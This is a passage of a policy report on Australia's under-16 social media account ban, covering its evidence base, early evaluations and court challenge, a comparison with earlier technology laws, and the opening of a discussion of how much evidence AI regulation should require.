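A court can fine a platform that does not take reasonable steps to enforce the minimum age, but children and parents face no penalty, according to the eSafety Commissioner's guide to the law, *Social media age restrictions*. Parliament did not define those steps. In a parliamentary library briefing, *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*, Fraser and Griffiths noted that the bill left them, including the choice of technology, to the regulator's guidelines. Under the guidelines, a self-declared age is not enough. The Act also bars platforms from accepting only government identity documents as proof of age.

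The regulator considers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube, among others, to be covered by the law. Online games and plain messaging apps are exempt. The law restricts only accounts, so a 12-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in. YouTube objected that this makes children less safe, because parental controls and limits for young users work only through an account.

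### What Parliament knew

Parliament passed the bill in about a week in November 2024. A parliamentary committee that had spent months studying social media had just called it a "wicked problem" and had not recommended an age limit. A second committee gave the public one day to comment on the bill and received about 15,000 submissions.

There was plenty of research on social media and adolescent mental health, but Barnes and colleagues describe it as largely correlational, with links that are often weak and vary with the child and the content. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of about 355,000 British and American adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Jonathan Haidt objected that this figure combines boys with girls, and social media with television. For girls and social media alone, he puts the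 correlation with poor mental health at 0.15 to 0.20, which would explain 2 to 4% of the variation. Early studies of violent games and aggression found a correlation of about the same size, but it shrank to between 0.06 and 0.11 in studies that followed children over time.

In 2022 Orben, Przybylski and colleagues reported on some 17,000 British people aged 10 to 21. Girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15 who used social media more than usual were slightly less satisfied with their lives a year later. This is some of the better evidence for an age limit on social media. But lower satisfaction also predicted more use later, so unhappy children may turn to social media. The results also do not show that 16 is the right cutoff.

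### Haidt and the critics

Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* (2024) made the best-known case for acting. As teenagers' social lives moved onto smartphones from the early 2010s, their rates of depression, anxiety and self-harm rose sharply in several English-speaking countries, especially among girls. Haidt blames lost sleep, less time with friends in person and constant comparison with other people. He recommends no social media before 16.

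Haidt also argues for a law rather than advice to parents. Children join because their friends have joined, and parents give in because other parents have. A family that refuses on its own isolates its child, whereas a rule for the whole age group would not. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a similar problem among American university students. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. The experiment did not test how leaving would affect students' mental health, and the students were older than the children the law covers.

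Haidt argues that, given the remaining uncertainty, heeding a false alarm would do little harm and could be reversed, while ignoring a true one would do lasting damage.

The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, replied that researchers had looked hard for large effects and found small, mixed or no associations. Where studies did find a link over time, she wrote, it was often because young people who already had mental health problems used the platforms more, or differently. The US National Academies of Sciences concluded in 2023 that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population. The timing argument is also weak by itself. People use the same reasoning to argue that violent games must be harmless because youth crime fell while sales rose.

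Other critics accepted that platforms harm some children but disputed that a ban would be an effective remedy. More than 140 experts signed an open letter to the prime minister in October 2024 that called a ban "too blunt an instrument". They preferred rules that would make the platforms safer for every child. Parliament had even less evidence about whether a ban would work than about whether platforms harm children, because no country had tried such a law.

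### Quitting and never joining

The strongest evidence that social media causes harm comes from trials in which researchers paid people to give it up. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American adults to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, some of which they spent with friends and family. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 54th percentile, but they knew less about the news. A later trial of about 35,000 people, before the 2020 election, found gains of 0.06 standard deviations from leaving Facebook and 0.04 from leaving Instagram.

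The results of smaller trials conflict. Christopher Ferguson, who co-wrote one of the analyses of violent games, pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect that he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that he had combined trials lasting a few days, when people who stop using social media may feel withdrawal, with trials lasting several weeks, which mostly found benefits.

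Even if Haidt and Rausch are right, the trials did not measure how never joining affects a child. Adults who quit may feel relief or withdrawal from breaking a habit of many years, which a child who never joined would not feel. The adults' friends stayed online, but a law that worked would keep a child's friends off too, so the child would miss less. The trials also lasted weeks, while the law covers years, including puberty. If harm builds up over that time, never joining would help much more than a month off. But children could also use those years to learn how to handle strangers, arguments and advertising, in which case those kept off until 16 would join unprepared.

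A study of American colleges comes closer to measuring what happens when a whole group joins social media at once. Facebook opened to one college after another from 2004, and Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used the differences in timing to find that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. But the students were about 18 or older, and Facebook then had no endless feed of recommended videos.

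The Australian law makes some children quit social media and stops others from starting. A 14-year-old with four accounts has to give them up, while an eight-year-old with none has to wait until 2033, when they turn 16, to open one. The first evaluations measure the experience of children who had to quit.

### Three months of the law

The eSafety Commissioner published the first official evaluation in July 2026, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its main academic partner. The evaluation is the survey described in the first section, which 803 children aged 10 to 15 answered just before the law began and again in March and April. Account ownership fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but recent use fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

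| Platform | Had own account before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Snapchat | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| TikTok | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Instagram | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| Facebook | 12.4% | 11.2% |

The falls in account ownership were statistically significant only for YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. Snapchat was the only platform whose use fell by a statistically significant amount, presumably because it is hard to use without an account. Children could log out of YouTube and keep watching.

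The children were about four months older in the second survey, and older children use social media more. In the sample studied by Barnes and colleagues, 51% of 12- and 13-year-olds used it daily before the law, compared with 78% of 14- and 15-year-olds, a rise of roughly 14 points per year of age. Without the law, four months of aging would therefore have raised daily use by 4 or 5 points, so the survey probably understates how far the law held use down. However, some children may have hidden accounts they were no longer supposed to have, which would make the law look more effective than it was. The survey does not show which bias is larger.

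Most children who had accounts after three months had not needed to hide anything. Half had not yet been asked to confirm their age, and 18.2% said the platform had guessed their age wrongly. Others had lied, as children did to get around the American age limit of 13, with 37.1% listing their age as 16 or over. Fewer used VPNs or had help from their parents.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the companies' counts. Platforms had removed access to 4.7 million accounts by mid-December. But Australia has about two million children aged 10 to 15, so a fall of 10.3 percentage points means about 200,000 fewer of them have accounts. Many children have several accounts, some of the closed accounts were probably dormant or belonged to younger children, and some children probably opened new ones. The number of closed accounts is therefore a poor measure of how many children left.

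ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) repeated another widely quoted figure, that seven in ten underage children kept their accounts. The figure comes from an earlier survey of parents and covers only children who already had accounts, so it does not contradict the 42.1%, which is a share of all children.

The evaluation found little or no change in children's well-being, offline activities or problematic internet use. Social media use fell by only 4.4 percentage points, so the evaluation was unlikely to detect any. If every child who stopped gained 0.09 standard deviations in well-being, as the adults who left Facebook did, the average child's well-being would rise by only 0.004 standard deviations. To detect that by comparing two groups, a survey would need about a million children in each. The regulator says the conditions for the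 law to improve children's lives are not yet in place.

### Comparing teenagers at the age limit

In June 2026 the BMJ published the independent study by Barnes and colleagues, which followed up 408 adolescents about three months after the law began. Its regression discontinuity analysis found no clear difference in use at age 16, but the study included too few teenagers to rule out a large effect in either direction. The estimate for time spent was similarly uncertain.

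The simple averages in the same paper are more informative.

| Age at follow-up | Used social media daily before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | 51% | 49% |
| 14–15 | 78% | 69% |
| 16 and over | 80% | 89% |

If the oldest group shows what would have happened without the law, the difference-in-differences estimate for daily social media use among 14- and 15-year-olds is (69 − 78) − (89 − 80) = −18 points. The teenagers also reported whether they used any of the restricted platforms daily. On that question, the younger group fell from 77% to 65% and the older group from 89% to 85%, so the estimate is only −8 points. With about 100 teenagers in the older group, each estimate has a margin of error of around 13 points either way. The answers to the two questions are also inconsistent, since before the law more of the oldest group reported daily use of restricted platforms (89%)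 than of social media as a whole (80%), perhaps because some of them do not think of YouTube as social media.

Barnes and colleagues did not plan this comparison, and it needs a larger sample, but it suggests that the law somewhat reduced use among 14- and 15-year-olds. The researchers also consider this possible. Their main test found no clear early reduction, which does not mean that the law had no effect.

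Friendships across the cutoff make that test harder to interpret. A 15-year-old and a 16-year-old are often in the same class. Suppose that without the law 80% of both ages would use social media daily. The law cuts this to 70% among 15-year-olds, and to 75% among 16-year-olds because some lose interest when their friends leave. The gap at the cutoff is then 5 points, although the law reduced use among 15-year-olds by 10 points. Wang found a similar spillover in Chinese boarding schools, where 18-year-olds played video games less after the government restricted their younger schoolmates.

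A 15-year-old whose classmates are turning 16 has a strong reason to stay on social media, while nearly all of a 12-year-old's friends are under the limit. If Haidt is right that children join because others have, the law should most help younger children whose friends all stay off. Comparing children just under and just over 16 cannot detect that benefit, however large the sample.

Three months is also a very short time. Platforms were still introducing checks, and only about two thirds of the under-16s who used restricted platforms had encountered one. The researchers think the law's full effects may take a decade to appear.

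### What families noticed

Beliefs about social media changed more than its use did. The share of children who thought most people their age used it fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, while use of the restricted platforms fell by less than 5 points. Fewer children thought those without it were missing out (36.3%, down from 43.3%). Among parents, 17.3% felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed, down from 22.6%. These are the beliefs Haidt wanted a law to change. The changes may matter for children who have yet to join, or they may reflect months of news coverage and fade.

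The share of parents who were unaware of their child's recent use also rose, from 23.3% to 33.3%, with the rise confined to parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. Some children may have begun to hide their use. Some parents may have assumed that the law had dealt with the problem, or been reluctant to say in a government survey that it had not. If children are hiding more, they will be slower to ask for help when something goes wrong, which would be a harmful side effect of the law.

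The eSafety Commissioner found that children used messaging apps and online games more often after the law, and that the share using Pinterest, which the Commissioner does not treat as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. In the sample studied by Barnes and colleagues, many more teenagers thought they spent extra time on messaging than thought they spent less. But more also said they spent extra time outdoors than said they spent less, and more had cut back on AI companions than had increased their use, contrary to the fear that children would move to chatbots. Some of these teenagers were over 16 and not restricted by the law, so it did not cause all of the changes.

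About two thirds of parents supported the law before it began (68.6%) and three months later (68.1%). Most children (65.4%) said it had not affected them. Among those who noticed an effect, some found it harder to keep in touch with friends, while others felt safer or under less pressure to be online. Parents reported no change in family conflict over technology.

### The government's answer

In response to these results, the government proposed doubling the maximum fine to A$99 million and letting the regulator demand evidence from platforms, app stores and companies that check ages. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*, a media release from late June, the communications minister, Anika Wells, accused platforms of "doing the bare minimum to get by". The Nightly's *Sweeping changes to under-16 social media ban as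 maximum penalty doubled* noted that no platform had been fined at that point.

The Senate sent the bill to an eight-week inquiry (Maguire, 2026, *Australian bill strengthening under-16 social media ban delayed for inquiry*). In early November, ABC News still gave the old maximum fine of A$49.5 million, while The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026) gave A$99 million. The higher figure is probably right, because Wells said of the commissioner in October, "Now she has more powers", and EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reported that the regulator's guidance listed A$109.2 million, exactly twice the amount it gave in July. The dollar figures rise over time because the law sets fines in penalty units, whose value increases.

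According to *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Wells expects the regulator to take Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube to court, but it had not filed a case by 20 October. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says that it has removed access to more than 750,000 accounts and that phones or app stores should check ages instead. To win, the regulator has to show that a company did not take reasonable steps to keep children from having accounts. Showing that children still have accounts is not enough alone, and the duty to take reasonable steps is vaguer than a duty to check every visitor's age.

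Enforcement should help with the half of account holders whom no platform had asked their age. It will do less about wrong age estimates, because even a diligent company's software makes mistakes near the age limit. At the High Court in November, the government's lawyer, Stephen Lloyd, said it was unclear whether the problem was weak technology or companies' failure to use it.

Ministers compare the law with minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Drinking ages reduce harm even though many teenagers evade them. Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin found that deaths in the United States rise by about 9% at the age of 21, when people can legally buy alcohol. But alcohol's dangers are undisputed, so China's limits on minors' gaming are a closer precedent. The Chinese government punished companies until minors'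 gaming fell, and Wang still found no clear gain in schoolwork or health. Better enforcement in Australia would test whether using less social media makes children healthier, but it might not.

### The High Court challenge

Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, want the High Court to strike the law down. The Digital Freedom Project argues that the law violates the freedom of political communication that the court has found implied in Australia's constitution. Reddit makes a similar argument, raises privacy concerns, and says it does not belong in the same category as the other platforms.

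The court heard both cases on 3 and 4 November 2026 and adjourned without setting a date for its ruling. The Express Tribune reported that Reddit's lawyer called the limit on minors' speech disproportionate to the benefits of keeping them off social media. Lloyd replied that the burden was modest, since children can still see some content without an account, and that the law's positive effects were proven. The published evaluations support that last claim only if a fall in accounts counts as a benefit in itself.

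The two halves of the defence also conflict, because the more children can still see without an account, the less the law restricts their speech and the less it protects them from the content. Similarly, the American adults who left Facebook knew less about current events, so a law that succeeded in keeping teenagers off social media might leave some of them less informed about politics. The court will weigh this possible harm against benefits that nobody has measured.

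### An evaluation that other countries did not wait for

Australia planned its evaluation before the law began, which almost no government in the earlier cases did. The eSafety Commissioner's *Social media age restrictions evaluation* describes a study that will follow more than 4,000 children and their parents for over two years. The first survey ran in November and December 2025, just before the limit took effect. Further surveys followed after three and six months, and more are due after one and two years. Researchers will also interview families, track phone use among children who agree to it, and link survey answers to health and education records. They registered their plans publicly, and their 11 academic advisers include Amy Orben, whose research has often found weaker effects than campaigners expected.

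The evaluation's design still has weaknesses. The regulator that enforces the law is also evaluating it, though it acknowledges the risk of bias and has outsiders review its reports. In October 2025 the government launched a national campaign called "For the good of their wellbeing", so families had heard its view before the first survey. The law took effect nationwide on the same day, so there is no comparison group of Australian children under 16 who weren't covered by it.

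The regulator plans to compare children who kept their accounts with those who lost them, but these groups will differ for reasons other than the law. A child who gives up after one age check may be more obedient, less attached to social media or more closely supervised than one who opens a new account, and any of these differences could explain better mental health. The linked records are more promising, because they could show whether trends in hospital visits or exam results changed for whole age groups after 2025.

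Barnes and colleagues planned their own one-year follow-up for December 2026. An independent review must start within two years of the law taking effect. The last round of the official survey is due in November and December 2027, so the review could begin before anyone has analysed the two-year results.

Other governments are moving quickly to set their own age limits. France's National Assembly voted in January 2026 to bar under-15s from social media accounts. The British government announced its limit of 16 in June, a month before the first official Australian results. Greece has passed a law for under-15s, Malaysia has announced a limit of 16, and politicians in Slovenia and Poland have proposed 15. Norway's government aims to put a bill to parliament by the end of 2026. In November, Australia's Parliament passed a much broader law, under which technology companies could face multibillion-dollar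 fines for failing to prevent foreseeable online harms (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, 2026). If children's lives improve from now on, researchers will find it hard to tell which of Australia's two laws caused the improvement.

Each country that adopts a limit also leaves one fewer country without a limit to compare it with. But the limits will start at different times and apply at different ages, so a 15-year-old in France may be free to join a platform that has to turn away a 15-year-old in Britain. Researchers could learn a lot from these differences if the countries survey children with the same questions, starting before the limits take effect.

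## Which laws worked, which backfired, and who predicted it

The table compares ten laws or groups of similar laws at each step from law to harm. There are more laws than the eight cases because the online abuse case includes both the American school laws and South Korea's identity checks, and the pornography case includes both the American and the British age checks. "Unmeasured" means that nobody has published a usable measurement, not that studies found no change. The row for China covers only the 2021 rule, because the best data on the 2019 rule mix children with adults. The last column is a judgement of how much trust the studies deserve.

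| Law | Harm targeted | Evidence beforehand | Compliance | Change in behaviour | Change in harm | Side harm | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US violent-game sales laws, 2000s | Aggression | Weak, disputed | Never in force | Never in force | Never in force | Never in force | None possible |
| South Korea's gaming curfew, 2011 | Game addiction, lost sleep | Weak | Unmeasured; some players borrowed accounts | 3.6 minutes a day less internet use, gone by 2014 | Little or none | *Minecraft* closed to minors | High |
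| China's gaming limit, 2021 | Game addiction, poor health | Weak | Substantial but incomplete | Time online down by about a fifth | No clear gain in health; happiness may have fallen; addiction unmeasured | Possibly less use of education apps | Medium |
| US school anti-bullying laws, 1999–2015 | Bullying, suicide | Strong on how common bullying was, weaker on its effects | Unmeasured | Bullying at school down by about a tenth | Probably fewer suicides among girls | No clear one | Medium |
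| South Korea's identity checks, 2007 | Online abuse | A few notorious cases | Unmeasured; YouTube opted out | Abusive comments down from 15.8% to 13.9% | Unmeasured | Larger data breach, less anonymous speech | Low |
| COPPA, 1998 | Collection of children's data | Strong on data collection, weak on physical danger | 19 of 50 children's sites after a year | Less collection on children's sites | Total data collected unmeasured | Fewer children's videos | Low overall, high for video uploads |
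| FOSTA, 2018 | Sex trafficking | Strong on Backpage, none that closing sites helps | Many sites went further than the law required | Other sites regained 73% of the lost ads | No change detected, with wide margins of error | Lost income for sex workers | Low |
| US state age checks for pornography, from 2023 | Children's exposure | Strong on exposure, weaker on its effects | Largest site mostly blocked users, two rivals ignored the laws | Adults' viewing down by about a tenth | Unmeasured | Adults lost access to lawful material | High for adults, none for children |
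| UK age checks for pornography, 2025 | Children's exposure | Strong on exposure, weaker on its effects | All of the ten largest sites, few small ones | Visits down by about a third, all ages | Unmeasured | Some adults gave up lawful viewing | Low |
| Australia's account limit, 2025 | Poor mental health | Disputed | Half of remaining account holders never asked their age | Accounts down by a fifth, use by a twentieth | None detected, too early | Possibly less parental awareness | Low |

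### Counting the results

Courts blocked the violent-game laws, which leaves nine. The first column below counts a law only where the evidence is clear, and the second also counts every doubtful case.

| Result | Clear cases | With doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Most of those bound by the law complied | 1 | 5 |
| The targeted behaviour fell | 1 | 9 |
| The targeted harm fell | 0 | 5 |
| The targeted harm rose (backfire) | 0 | 3 |
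| The law caused a side harm | 3 | 8 |

China's 2021 rule is the only clear case in each of the first two rows, because it is the only law for which researchers have found a substantial change in the people it targeted, relative to a similar group outside it. The strict count excludes the school laws because bullying may have been falling before they took effect, and the pornography checks because the studies followed adults or people of all ages. By the loosest standard, every law changed something. Even the Korean curfew slightly reduced internet use for two years.

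The number of laws that reduced harm depends partly on which behaviours count as harms. If an abusive comment, the collection of a child's data and a child's viewing of pornography are harms in themselves, then the Korean identity checks, COPPA and the British age checks, respectively, probably reduced harm. The other two doubtful successes are the school laws, where suicides among girls fell, and the Korean curfew, where one of two studies found slightly less addiction.

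Three laws may have backfired, though none of these claims has good support. China's rule aimed to protect mental health, but minors' happiness may have fallen. FOSTA may have hidden a rise in trafficking by removing a source of evidence. COPPA may have led children to give false ages on general sites that collect more data than children's sites do.

The most likely result lies between the two columns. Four laws probably reduced the behaviour they targeted by a worthwhile amount: China's rule, the school laws, the British checks and COPPA on children's sites. Only the school laws probably also reduced a harm beyond that behaviour.

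One success in nine is 11%, but nine cases are too few for a precise base rate. If the laws were random draws from all such laws, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from under 1% to 48%. With five successes, the interval would be 21% to 86%. Reclassifying a single law moves the rate by 11 percentage points. The laws are also not random draws, since several applied to the same few companies and two came from the same country within five years.

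### Forecasts and outcomes

Opponents most often predicted that people would get round these laws, and every law that tried to keep people off a service failed to stop some of them. That prediction could hardly fail, because a few people evade almost any rule. A forecast of how many would do so, and how much it would matter, would have been more useful. Children in *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), a study of age checks on social media, described the checks as easy to get round. Many Chinese minors got round China's rule by borrowing adults' accounts, but minors' time online still fell substantially. Critics who expected the rule to collapse were wrong, though self-reports probably exaggerate its success.

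Some critics also misjudged where people would go. R Street, an American think tank that favours less regulation of technology, wrote that age checks push people towards lesser-known and more dangerous pornography sites. In Brown and colleagues' data, almost all the displaced viewing went to two of the world's largest sites, not lesser-known ones. R Street also reported that one VPN service's traffic rose by 275% on the day Texas passed its law, but a one-day jump is a poor guide to lasting use. In Britain, most of the initial rise in VPN use disappeared within months.

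Critics of FOSTA made better predictions. Senator Ron Wyden warned that traffickers would become harder to find, and they did, though mainly because the government seized Backpage. The Justice Department expected part of the bill to make prosecutions harder. Prosecutors rarely brought charges under the new crime FOSTA created, partly because older laws already worked. Critics also predicted that more women would die, but nobody knows whether they were right.

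The school laws worked better than sceptics had reason to expect, given that most only required written policies. *Do State Laws Suppress Bullying at Schools and Online?* (Sparks, 2015) reported an early finding that students in states whose laws included at least one of 16 federally recommended components were 24% less likely to say they had been bullied, and 20% less likely to say they had been bullied online. But the researchers compared states using a single survey from 2011, so they could not tell whether the states with better laws already had less bullying. Studies that followed states over time found a fall in school bullying about half as large, and they disagree about online bullying.

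Supporters were wrong more often about benefits than about behaviour. They expected China's gaming limits to improve schoolwork and South Korea's curfew to reduce addiction. When South Korea announced the end of the curfew, the ministries responsible said it was having no positive effect (Bahk, *Korea to lift game curfew for children*). According to The China Project, the Chinese industry report that declared addiction "basically resolved" also found that about 15% of families with young players reported unapproved spending in games, a significant drop in a year. That drop may be a real benefit, but no independent study has confirmed it.

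Three months into Australia's account limit, fewer children believed that most people their age use social media. Haidt had hoped for this change, and the limit's supporters can claim it as one early success. Barnes and colleagues recorded a forecast that use would fall among under-16s and hold steady among older teenagers, but daily use fell only among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among the oldest.

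### Evidence of harm and power to enforce

Laws based on strong evidence of harm did not reliably work better. Congress had good evidence about what Backpage was doing and how websites collected children's data, but neither of the laws it passed in response clearly reduced the harm. China had weak evidence that gaming damages children, yet its gaming rule changed behaviour more than any other.

Two pairs of laws let us compare enforcement where the evidence of harm was similar. In one pair, the South Korean and Chinese governments both feared gaming addiction and had little proof of its scale, but China's rule was far stricter and also covered phones. Minors' internet use fell much more in China than in South Korea.

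American states and the UK also acted on similar evidence about children and pornography. XVideos and XNXX obeyed only the British rule, which probably explains part of the larger fall in traffic in the UK. Within the United States, the strictest school laws also seem to have done the most. Sun and Zhao found no overall effect on younger children, but in states with strong or moderate laws, children's interpersonal skills improved by 0.046 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The gain is small, and states with strict laws may differ in other ways.

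The evidence of harm seems to matter once a law has changed behaviour. Chinese minors played less, but Wang detected little benefit to them, as one would expect if gaming was not doing most of them much harm. In American schools, bullying fell modestly, and suicides among girls probably fell too. Two laws are too few to establish this pattern, but it would explain why good enforcement and good evidence of harm could each fail without the other.

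A law's results also depend on who has to act. China's rule bound companies that needed the government's permission to operate, and American schools answer to the states that fund them. Age checks for pornography, by contrast, depend on thousands of websites, many of them abroad. COPPA let general-audience sites avoid its compliance costs by nominally banning children under 13.

However, stricter enforcement can add to the side harms. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that governments may be tempted to ban VPNs, which many employees use to reach their company's systems, or to block Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. If phones check ages, governments may also want to stop people from installing open-source software that could switch off the check. Each step would block a way around the law but also harm people with lawful reasons to use these tools.

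### How accurate governments' own forecasts are

Supporters of the ten laws seldom said how far the harm would fall, so their forecasts are hard to score. American environmental and workplace safety agencies do make numerical forecasts for their rules, and researchers have checked some of them. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared forecasts with outcomes for 25 rules, mostly American. It counted a forecast as accurate if the outcome fell within the forecast's stated margin of error or within 25% of the forecast.

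The agencies overestimated the total cost of 12 rules and underestimated it for two. Five forecasts were accurate, and there was too little data to judge the other six. The abstract's count of six underestimates refers to cost per unit of pollution. Unexpected inventions explain part of the overestimate. Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide from power stations ran as high as $1,500 a ton, while permits to emit a ton later sold for about $150. Equipment for cleaning the exhaust gases removed around 95% of the sulphur dioxide instead of the expected 80 to 85%. Delay may also reduce costs, because companies that win two more years by protesting that a rule is unaffordable can use the time to find cheaper methods.

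The agencies also overestimated reductions in pollution or exposure in nine cases, underestimated them in four, and were about right in ten. One reason for the overestimates was poor compliance. In an example from Harrington and colleagues, an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each and cut their emissions from 100 units to 25, which would remove 7,500 units for $20 million, or about $2,667 a unit. If weak enforcement or faulty equipment leaves emissions at 50, the plants still spend the forecast $20 million but remove only 5,000 units, a third fewer than expected, at $4,000 a unit.

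Later work points the same way, though less strongly. *Retrospective analysis of US federal environmental regulation* made 34 comparisons across nine case studies and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) reviewed studies of 13 major environmental rules. It attributes the errors partly to engineering models that do not reflect how firms make decisions and to mistakes about what would have happened without the rule.

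The effects of technology laws are probably harder to forecast than those of environmental laws. An environmental agency can measure what comes out of a chimney and usually knows which plants it regulates, but lawmakers who restrict an app have to guess what millions of children will do instead. If the environmental pattern carries over, companies tend to overstate what compliance will cost, and governments tend to overstate how much compliance they will get.

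### The laws that nobody measured

Researchers evaluate an unusual selection of laws, even in environmental regulation. Harrington and colleagues asked more than 50 experts for rules with good evidence on both forecast and outcome. Several experts were sure such evidence existed for a particular rule, but the researchers could not find it. Eight of the 25 rules in their final sample used market incentives such as tradable permits, although such rules make up a tiny fraction of all regulation. The researchers suspect this is because permit prices are easy to collect and economists like to study policies that economists invented.

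Governments have little reason to fill the gaps, because agencies risk embarrassment if they find that their own rules failed. Every American president since Jimmy Carter has urged agencies to review old rules, but Fraas and colleagues report that these reviews rarely measure what the original rule cost and achieved. In a US Federal Reserve note, *How to Design Rules for Ex-Post Evaluation*, Kay and Migueis (2025) add that if a rule is written without evaluation in mind, its effects may be impossible to measure later.

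Technology laws have the same gap. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate American states' age-verification laws against their legal objectives. The method could help judges, but it would not show what children see. Researchers have tracked adults' viewing in some of these states, but they have not tracked children's viewing in any of them. Most states also extended their bullying laws to electronic messages before the national survey asked about electronic bullying.

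Selective publication can distort the record further. Suppose that a type of law cuts bullying by 3% and that many teams each estimate the effect with a standard error of 3 points. Only about one team in six would find a statistically significant reduction, and their estimates would average about 7.5%. If journals published only those estimates, readers would think the law worked two and a half times as well as it does. Such selection may have inflated the estimates for school laws, where researchers have tested many outcomes and subgroups.

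Opponents of regulation can introduce the opposite bias by collecting failures. R Street's examples include European cookie banners, German age limits for pornography, and a 2009 French law that threatened to cut off internet access for people who repeatedly shared pirated files. The list shows that online rules can fail, but not how often, because R Street was looking for failures.

Headline writers also favour large numbers. In June 2026, The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) cited eSafety Commissioner figures showing that account ownership fell from 49.7% before the law to 31.3% after it. The regulator's fuller evaluation, published in July, found a fall of about a fifth.

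Early results can also overstate or understate a law's effect. In Choi and colleagues' first-year result, the Korean curfew looked slightly effective. The effect then faded, although it lasted longer among girls and students with low grades. The American school laws seem to have grown more effective over time.

Some benefits could take longer to appear than any of these studies lasted. Wang cites Barwick and colleagues (2024), who used the random assignment of roommates at Chinese universities to study phone apps and found that heavier use lowered students' grades and starting wages. The researchers estimate that extending the three-hour weekly gaming limit to university students would modestly raise their first salaries. If younger children benefit in the same way, the gain will appear when they start work, and those who were six or seven when China introduced its rule will not finish university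 until the mid-2030s.

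## How much evidence AI regulation should require

Most evaluations of earlier technology laws appeared years after the laws passed, and researchers could not evaluate some laws at all. Legislators therefore have to decide how much evidence to require before passing AI laws. Some commentators tell them to wait until the current alarm passes, as earlier alarms did. Many researchers want strong evidence before governments impose strict rules, while others reply that nobody will collect that evidence unless governments require it.

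### The technology panic argument

In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), Grady and Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argue that every new technology goes through a cycle of fear. At first few people know about the technology. Then campaigners, threatened industries, journalists and politicians spread alarm. The public starts using the technology, sees that the worst predictions were wrong, and moves on to the next fear. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed cheap novels for suicides, and newspapers in the 1920s blamed jazz for murder. Grady and Castro place generative AI (systems that produce text, images and music on request) in the stage of rising alarm and urge policymakers to pause all new rules aimed at it until the cycle ends. A decade earlier, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warned that "technopanics" lead to rules that block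 useful inventions.

New technologies have repeatedly caused alarm that later seemed misplaced. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Many parents today would be delighted to find their child listening to a radio play. The psychologist Orben (2020) retells this story in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* but draws a different lesson from it.

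Orben explains why research keeps failing to settle these fears. Politicians gain attention by confronting a new technology, then leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have no general theory of how media affect people, so they start with a crude question, such as whether radio harms children. They take years to reach better questions, such as which children are affected, by which content and which uses. By then the public is worried about a newer technology, and the research starts over. With violent video games, the most careful studies appeared only after the US Supreme Court had ruled.

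On this account, fears about radio faded because newer technologies gave people something else to worry about, not because anyone proved radio harmless. Orben expects some future technologies to be harmful and wants governments to be able to spot them quickly. In *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler study how people's own experience shapes which technologies they fear, and make no claim about whether those technologies do harm. Neither explanation of people's fears shows that the fears are mistaken.

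Grady and Castro's advice to wait until alarm fades also has a logical problem. Alarm about a harmless technology fades and the pause ends, but if the technology does serious harm, the alarm may never fade and the government would still be waiting. They could also choose their examples of books, recorded sound and films knowing how the fears turned out. Someone who chose cigarettes, leaded petrol and asbestos would find a different cycle.

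Even in Grady and Castro's examples, some fears were justified. Sound films did put most cinema musicians out of work. Grady and Castro concede that composers had a legitimate complaint about copyright, and that society sometimes prevented harms by adapting. It adapted partly because people complained. American musicians, for instance, won royalties after their union stopped recording in 1942.

*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) makes the milder claim that at least some moral concerns about AI may subside, as concerns about portable cameras did. That is probably true, but it doesn't help a legislator work out which concerns will subside.

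### How often past alarms were false

If false alarms were very common, legislators would have good reason to discount new warnings. Three attempts to count false alarms produced very different counts.

| Count | Cases | How the cases were chosen | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Tickner | 88 | Alarms that critics of regulation had called false | 4 (5%) |
| Mazur | 31 | Public controversies over health risks, 1948–1971 | 13 (42%) |
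| Green and Armstrong | 26 | Forecasts of catastrophe with calls for strong action | 26 (100%) |

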